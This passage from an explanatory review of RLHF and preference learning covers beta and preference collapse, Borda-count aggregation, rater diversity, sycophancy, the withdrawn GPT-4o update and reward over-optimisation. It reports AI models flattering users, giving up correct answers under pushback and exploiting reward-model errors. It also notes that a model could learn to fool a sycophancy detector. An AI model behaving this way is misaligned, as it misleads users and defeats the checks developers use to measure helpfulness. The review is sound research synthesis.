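| 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 37% |

Only the top left cell, where β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, reproduces the raters' split. With the same reference model and β = 0.1, the majority's preferred response gets 98% of the probability. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to remove the other response completely.

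Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" and trace it to a small β and a lopsided reference model. The top right cell shows that a lopsided reference model can even override the majority. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

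Differences in length may explain part of this, because the probability of a text usually falls exponentially as it gets longer. A short and a long statement of the same view may therefore have very different probabilities, and many other texts could express that view too. So the measurement doesn't show that the reference models strongly favoured one opinion.

Xiao and colleagues also found a way to make the target match the rewards. They replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that training maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y). By the same algebra as for the tilted distribution, the optimum is

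π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The reference model has disappeared, and the 60/40 split comes out as 60/40 wherever training starts.

Removing the reference model can lead to meaningless text, because the number of possible meaningless strings is enormous and the formula gives each of them some probability. In one sample, Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token, rose from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to responses to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. With this restriction, the divergence between the models' preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Because the comparison was with the reward model,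 these figures do not show that the outputs matched what people prefer.

It is also unclear whether a model should always match the split in preferences. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. An assistant that represents those customers should presumably keep the proportions. But if 60% of raters prefer a correct answer to a mistaken one, nobody wants the model to give the mistaken one 40% of the time. Both cases can produce identical comparisons and so identical rewards. When developers choose β, they decide, knowingly or not, how to treat the minority preference.

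In practice, β may also correct for a faulty reward model. Reward models tend to overfit the comparisons they are trained on, and Xiao and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by β can recalibrate them. We can be sure that a β other than 1 is a distortion only if the original rewards were correct.

### Raters with different aims

When raters split 60 to 40 between two responses, they may belong to two groups that want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not available to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, the day of the week and the criterion the rater was told to apply.

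When the data contain hidden context, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. Borda count is a voting rule in which candidates collect points for their positions on each ballot. The proof assumes that data are unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit any scores.

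This rule can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B receives the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have received the higher reward.

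Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would have the highest reward. Voting theorists know that participants can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate AI responses now have the same incentive.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on the judgements of its customers, most of whom are from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose they make up 80% of customers and lose 1 unit of value each from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2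 units to the average customer. But the comparisons show only that 80% prefer an answer that leaves it out, so the reward for mentioning the grant is 1.39 lower than the reward for omitting it.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, Borda count and average value give the same order if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. They also prove that no method can recover the order of average values from comparisons in every case. Average value is not obviously the right standard either, since it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

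They also tested a real instance of hidden context. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, then had them compare pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce something harmful. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time. The model trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

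Their own method predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the raters were applying different standards. When the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range, the preference for harmful answers fell to 13.4% in the best version. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

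### What unlimited comparisons cannot tell

Besides disagreement between raters, another difficulty is that preference data records only which response is better, not by how much. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how good a model can become by learning from such data, assuming an ideal rater who never makes a mistake and can compare any two responses on request, without limit.

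In their model, pretraining produces a set of strategies for answering, and post-training learns which strategy to use for which query. The language model cannot distinguish every query, so it has to treat some different queries alike. Queries correspond to voters and strategies to candidates.

A small example, with numbers patterned on theirs, shows what goes wrong. A model cannot tell three queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them.

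| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Borda count gives two points to the best strategy for each query and one point to the second best. Strategy C is the most valuable overall, but it ranks second on every query, so training by Borda count selects A.

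The general theorem applies to any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons. For each such pair, there is some measure of value on which the trained model is worse than the best attainable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds when queries greatly outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal ways of representing them. Because this is a worst-case result, it shows that no algorithm is always safe, but it does not show that ordinary post-training loses this much.

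Earlier proofs showed that comparisons can be enough to find the optimum. They assumed that the inconsistency in people's choices reveals how strongly they prefer one response to another, as it does in the usual Bradley–Terry model, where a 73% preference means a difference of one unit. Zhao and colleagues respond that nobody can verify this relationship, and that it seems unlikely to hold for reasoning tasks. They prove that if the odds of preferring a response are proportional to its value rather than to the exponential of its value, comparisons can again lead to a poor model. Whether comparisons are enough therefore depends on whether people's inconsistency is a reliable guide to how much they care, which is an empirical question.

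To see which strategies raters might disfavour, the researchers generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one in which the model backtracked to check its steps and one in which it did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, usually preferred the direct answer, whether it received InstructGPT's labelling instructions or a much shorter prompt. Backtracking is unnecessary on many questions but essential on a few, so it resembles strategy C. Real raters might choose differently, especially if they cared about how reliable a method is across many questions.

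In theory, the remedy requires fairly few numerical scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result in which the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of scores is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters might supply this information by flagging especially bad responses or saying how strong their preferences are. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to make the scores consistent between raters in practice.

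### Whose preferences

Someone has to choose the raters before any of these problems arise. The roughly 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a screening test. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the labellers for an earlier OpenAI project as varied in background but more likely to be White and American.

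The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes these rates as quite high for such a complex task. But very different patterns of opinion could produce them. Two labellers would agree about 73% of the time if every comparison divided labellers 84 to 16, or if labellers were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so most of its data could not be used to tell these patterns apart.

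The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers mattered as well as those of the labellers. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The customers whose prompts OpenAI used had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* claims alignment only with a specific group. It adds that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once, and that following the average labeller may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority.

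### Which responses people could choose from

A broader group of raters would not be enough if they all had to choose between similar responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested this by surveying nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each participant chose one of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing.

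The researchers had prepared three of the responses by hand to differ in values. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study. One dimension contrasts traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones, and the other contrasts economic and physical security with individual self-expression. The fourth response was the default output of a Llama model.

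In all five countries, people's choices spread widely around a balanced middle. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and classified the responses with GPT-4o. In English, all 21 models leaned almost exclusively towards secular and self-expressive values, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. Between 60% and 80% of the time, four responses sampled from a model included no traditional response, or none that emphasised security. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help.

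This limits what a model can learn from comparisons. One of the paper's examples is a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, raters who prefer a faith-based answer cannot express that preference, however many of them there are.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters with PRISM, a dataset whose raters come from many backgrounds. They had a model relabel the dataset's comparisons according to each of the four values, then tried to train or prompt Llama models towards that value. With ordinary sampled responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance. Win rates rose to around 70–90% when the candidates were instead four responses that a single model wrote together to represent diverse values. The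 same model labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so the win rates measure whether training could pick up a known preference, not whether real users were happier.

They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% of all comparisons include the rater's explanation. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt, which InstructGPT's data rarely allowed.

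### A game in place of a score

Munos and colleagues respond to the problem of cycles by giving up scores altogether. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle, and it depends much less on which pairs appeared in the data. The target is then the policy, or distribution of responses, that does best against its strongest opponent:

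π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. For the cycle of three responses, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. A policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C, but the even mixture wins half its comparisons against any policy.

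Munos and colleagues argue that this reflects diverse preferences better than a reward does. Suppose the group that ranks A first grows slightly, so that the three groups are 34%, 33% and 33%. A now has the highest reward by a tiny margin, and maximising reward without a penalty gives A every time. The equilibrium hardly changes, giving A and C 34% each and B 32%. RLHF with a KL penalty and β = 1 would also barely move from a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, so the contrast with it would be much weaker.

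They also show that raters can more often prefer the option with the lower average reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a language model must either always give C or mix A and B in the ratio 2 to 1. The mixture has the higher average reward, 0.73, but raters would prefer C to the mixture 50.5% of the time.

However, the game does not solve the 60/40 case. With only two responses, always giving A is the unique equilibrium, because any policy that sometimes gives B loses to it on average. Munos and colleagues also study a version with a KL penalty of weight τ. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the target odds of A to B are exp(0.1/τ), so A gets 52% at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 0.1. A target of 60% requires τ of about 0.25, and the preferences don't determine that value. The game handles cycles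 soundly where a reward was unsuitable, but someone still has to decide how often the model should give the response that a minority prefers.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) develops an algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which typically generate images. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the penalised version, which has exactly one equilibrium.

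### More than one target

Another option is to define a separate distribution for each group or person. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggested models that users could condition on the preferences of particular groups. In the notation of the previous section, this replaces π(y|x) with π(y|x, g), where g identifies a group or a person. The student who needs to know about the Pell Grant and the one who doesn't would then have different targets, because g would give the model the context that was hidden before.

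Zhang and colleagues describe several such programmes under the name pluralistic alignment. Some personalise a model to each user, some combine judgements by an explicit voting rule, and some try to reproduce the spread of opinion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) addresses whose values the method reflects, and tentatively proposes how developers could choose evaluators, guide them and combine their feedback. All these approaches depend on data on who preferred what, and Community Alignment supplies such data from only five countries.

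Personalisation also has limits that better data won't remove. OpenAI's researchers pointed out in 2022 that many responses affect people other than the user. When users and those people disagree, someone must decide whose preferences count.

### Written standards

Developers have always given raters some guidance, so InstructGPT's comparisons were partly judgements about how well a response met OpenAI's instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues went further in *Constitutional AI* (2022) by making a written standard primary for harmlessness. A model criticised and revised its own responses according to a list of principles, then a model judged which of two responses better followed a principle. Those judgements replaced human comparisons of harmfulness in training the reward model.

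Such documents have since grown. OpenAI began publishing its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains why they should behave as it describes. The public can criticise a written standard, unlike the tastes of 40 contractors. A written standard can also require an assistant to mention the Pell Grant even if most customers would rather it didn't.

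A specification still does not define a distribution. If a judge passes or fails each response, the specification determines which responses are acceptable, but their relative proportions come from the reference model, as they do when rewards are equal. If the judge compares responses, deriving a distribution from its comparisons requires the same assumptions as deriving one from human comparisons. Principles can also conflict, and whoever resolves the conflict must again use their own judgement.

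*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) makes a philosophical case for such standards that goes beyond the problem of counting votes. It argues that preferences do not adequately represent human values. A record that someone chose one answer does not show whether they chose it because they found it kind, accurate or merely short. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. A person who cannot choose between a comforting answer and a frank one may still be unable to choose after the frank one is slightly improved. If the two answers had started with equal scores, the improvement would have made the frank one preferable.

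Rational choice theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It requires at most that preferences be consistent, and consistent preferences can be cruel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had already cited a similar proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 recommended principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. A defender of preferences can reply that negotiation and endorsement also require some way of combining what different people want, so the problems of voting arise again when people choose principles. But they take a different form, because people can give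 reasons for and against a proposed standard and revise it, while a reward model receives only their choices.

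## Where does what raters approve of differ from what helps?

Even when raters agree with one another, so that there are no conflicting preferences to combine, their approval is only a measurement of helpfulness. They usually judge quickly and often have no way to check what they read.

The measurement can go wrong because raters share a mistake, such as a liking for agreement, or because the reward model fits their judgements badly. If h(y) is how helpful a response really is, on the same scale as the reward, then

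r(y) = h(y) + raters' shared error + reward model's error

In the tilted distribution, one unit of error changes the odds between two responses as much as one unit of real helpfulness does, and a smaller β magnifies both effects.

### Agreement with the user

The best-studied shared error is a preference for sycophancy, agreement with the user at the expense of truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

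Developers replaced those models long ago, but the paper's explanation is still influential. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness. A regression on these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, raters favoured truthful responses, but they also favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently one of the strongest predictors of their choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%.

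The researchers also gave crowdworkers pairs of responses to 266 misconceptions, one agreeing persuasively and the other explaining the mistake. The workers, who could not look anything up, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts.

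Agreement is often appropriate, though, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The data came from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses to their own prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

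| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement nearly disappears in HH-RLHF when a moral or interpersonal claim is invalid, but in Chatbot Arena it is largest for such claims. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this arrangement worsens the bias, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour a response that repeats it. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

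If most users in a dataset are right, raters will properly reward responses that agree with them. A reward model trained on those ratings may then wrongly learn that agreement is good in general, even though the raters made no mistake.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the cause.

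OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and went by the users' response. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the test could not show that approval was the wrong thing to measure.

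### Where sycophancy enters training

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after SFT as after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. SFT also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. However, larger models that had undergone preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so raters' tastes could have entered through that data.

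Part of the dispute comes from using one word, "sycophancy", for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured both in 13 versions of openly available models. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards B. The base models shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that predicts human text, since experts' answers in that text tend to be right.

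The other behaviour is giving up an answer already stated. When the user merely said that the answer seemed wrong, base models mostly kept it. Under the same challenge, every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even at equal levels of certainty. In Tülu 3 the behaviour was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage of post-training.

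The base models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers under pressure, which seems to contradict this. But their benchmark used stronger challenges, including arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues found that one base model, Llama 3.1, switched about half the time when the user named an alternative answer, so the strength of the challenge may explain some of the difference.

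Preference training can also create sycophancy without any rater preferring it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that OLMo 3 7B gave up correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. For almost half of its DPO data, the developers took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one.

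Training on this part of the data alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 comparisons in the full dataset contained a user correcting a fact, and the assistant did not give in to a false correction in any of them.

The mathematics of DPO suggests how this could happen. If model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. The tilted distribution is then

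π*(y) = π0(y) [p_C(y)/p_R(y)]^(1/β) / Z

When DPO trains on preferred responses from model C and rejected responses from model R, it makes a response more likely in proportion to how much more often C would give it than R. If the trained model extends that pattern to new prompts, it can pick up C's sycophancy even when none of the training examples are sycophantic. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio of C's sycophancy rate to R's explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

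Yang and colleagues measured an increase of only 3.3 points for the same DPO stage of OLMo 3 on their pushback benchmark, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and challenges. Across these studies, preference training is one of several sources of sycophancy.

### Length, formatting and favoured words

Style also affects judgements of quality. Judges can reward length for its own sake, although a longer response may also be better because it contains more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to compare a model's usual responses with those it gave when asked to be concise or verbose. The concise responses won 22.9% of comparisons, and the verbose ones won 64.3%.

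Formatting can have a similar effect on reward models. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model a marked bias towards features such as lists and bold type by adding comparisons that favoured them. These comparisons made up less than 1% of the training data.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigated why models overuse words such as "delve". The study imitated preference data collection by asking people to choose between versions of a text, and participants systematically preferred versions containing some of these words. A reader who meets the same words in every response may well tire of them, but a rater who sees one comparison at a time has no reason to object. Raters' liking for typical text, discussed in a later section, raises a similar problem.

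### How optimisation enlarges a small error

A small β can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model, just as it exaggerated the 60% majority in the previous section. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer any agreeing response to any correction 55% of the time. The target then agrees 23% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 0.1.

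Shapira and colleagues prove that the target agrees more often than the reference model exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections. When rewards vary within each group, comparing the average rewards is not enough to tell whether this condition holds. Suppose the reference model again agrees 20% of the time and every correction has a reward of 1. Suppose also that 95% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0, while the other 5%, which the reward model badly overrates, have a reward of 4. The average reward is then 0.2 for agreeing responses, compared with 1 for corrections.

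| β | Target's rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 84% |

Training reduces sycophancy when the penalty is strong. As the penalty coefficient β falls, the few overrated responses come to dominate, so a developer who tested only a strong penalty would wrongly conclude that the reward model was safe to optimise.

Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a false suggestion and generated, for each one, 64 responses that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Raising n increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that optimising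 against Claude 2's reward model made some forms of sycophancy more common and others less common.

### The over-optimisation curve

The general problem is reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first described systematically how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because collecting human judgements at every step would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised language models against these, and scored the results with the gold model.

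They measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL(π‖π0) and found that these formulas fitted the gold reward, counted from its starting value:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a′ − b′ log d)

The constants a, b, a′ and b′ depend on the experiment, including the size of the reward model. In both cases the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a/(2b), and for reinforcement learning it is where log d = a′/b′ − 1.

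For best-of-n, d follows from n alone. If no two responses have the same reward, the method multiplies each response's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

KL(π‖π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gain in gold reward is 0.61 at n = 4, peaks at 0.83 when n is about 43, and falls to 0.66 at n = 1,000. More samples keep raising the measured reward, but increasingly by finding responses that the reward model overrates.

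Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward attainable at a given distance, so in these experiments it acted much like stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline with DPO and related methods, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues' theorem shows that the direction of change can also differ from prompt to prompt, and an average curve hides these differences.

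The gold model's judgements are correct by definition, so the curve shows only the smaller reward model's error and leaves out any mistakes the raters share. If people consistently approve of flattery, their approval could keep rising while the responses become less helpful, as may have happened in OpenAI's user test.

### Faulty data or a faulty account?

A defender of the distribution account can reply that these are faults in the data, and that the target is still P(helpful response | instruction), which developers have estimated badly. Korbak and colleagues' distinction between choosing a target and approximating it supports this reply. Sycophantic raters lead to the wrong target, but the formula for the tilted distribution is still correct and even predicts how far the error will spread.

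The reply does save the mathematics, but RLHF then approaches a distribution of responses that a reward model predicts raters will approve of. Calling this the distribution of helpful responses assumes that the reward measures helpfulness accurately. The damage also depends on more than the data. In the example with the 55% preference, the same comparisons led to 23% or 65% agreement, depending on β. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, no single comparison was responsible for the sycophancy, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious ones had little effect on it.

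### What reduces the errors

Better raters should reduce shared mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Community Alignment, which used varied raters, shows almost no overall preference for agreement. But Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers still did worse on harder misconceptions despite having no connection with the user, because being independent does not give raters knowledge they lack. Even with better raters, a reward model can learn their preferences incorrectly, and Gao and colleagues' results favour larger reward models and more comparisons to address this.

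AI raters can help if developers direct them well. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. Selecting responses by these scores reduced sycophancy, but there was still much room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, when the ordinary reward model selected the best of 4,096 responses, the result was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

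AI raters have their own biases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews studies in which they favoured longer responses, the response shown first, and responses from their own family of models. Ways to reduce these biases include correcting scores for length, varying the order of responses, and using raters from other model families.

Raters who judge a response immediately don't yet know whether its advice worked. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by simulating the likely consequences of a response and showing them to the evaluator before asking for a judgement. In a study with human users, models trained this way were better at helping people reach their goals than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and users were also more satisfied with them. An unrealistic simulation would introduce new errors into the training.

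Written criteria help only if they are applied well. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded that it needed evaluations to back its stated goals, and it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Criteria can also make inappropriate agreement worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that played these values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

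Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false claims that keeps the trained model from doing so more often than the reference model. The penalty is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing responses and corrections. In the example with overrated responses, the penalty is 0.30 at β = 1 and 1.5 at β = 0.5, so a penalty that suits light optimisation is too small for heavier optimisation. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement, which a model could learn to fool. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the full procedure in training.

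Some of the pressure to agree arises only when people use the finished assistant. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, without changing the models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

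## How far does post-training move a model, and from what starting point?

KL(π‖π0) measures how far a trained model has moved from its reference model, but not how far the reference model already was from the distribution of internet text. Outsiders cannot work out that earlier shift for most models, because developers keep their training data secret. Olmo 3 is an exception, since the Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of its training.

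### How developers make a base model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base model training. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other natural sources. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens of selected material. The last stage prepares the model for long documents, using 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size.

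Even the first stage's data is far from a random sample of the web. The researchers removed duplicates, then chose the final mix from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens, setting the share of each source and repeating higher-quality documents. Earlier models in the series were also trained on filtered data. *OLMo* (2024) describes filtering the first model's text by language, quality and content. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages for OLMo 2 came from a crawl that had already been deduplicated and filtered by rules, and only the top 10% as ranked by a quality classifier were used.

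The tilted distribution describes this kind of selection too. If developers keep or repeat each document y with weight w(y), the corpus becomes

q(y) = p_web(y) w(y) / Z

which has the same form as the target of RLHF, with w(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β). Keeping the top tenth of documents sets w to 1 for those and 0 for the rest, and KL(q‖p_web) is then log 10, or 2.3 per document. In the invented example with two writers, suppose that a classifier keeps 30% of the pages by people explaining things to children and 5% of the pages by compilers of exercises. Among pages that open like the moon-landing prompt, the compilers' share falls from 80% to 40%, before anyone has trained the model to follow an instruction.

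Midtraining goes further in the same direction. Its 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total, combine the best of the pretraining data with mathematics and code problems, general-knowledge questions and examples of instruction following. Some of the mathematics is synthetic, written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces, the written reasoning that some models produce before an answer, to prepare the model for post-training. They also judged candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training.

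A small share of such data can have a large effect, because its influence depends on how common it is in contexts like the current one. Suppose that 1% of documents are conversations with an assistant, all containing a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and that one in 100,000 other documents contains the same marker. A model that had learned these proportions would assign odds of about 1,000 to 1 that a text containing the marker was a conversation with an assistant.

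The evidence for such an effect in real models is mostly indirect. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on chat models' answers and tend to answer bare questions, which is consistent with the effect, but they differ from other base models in many other ways.

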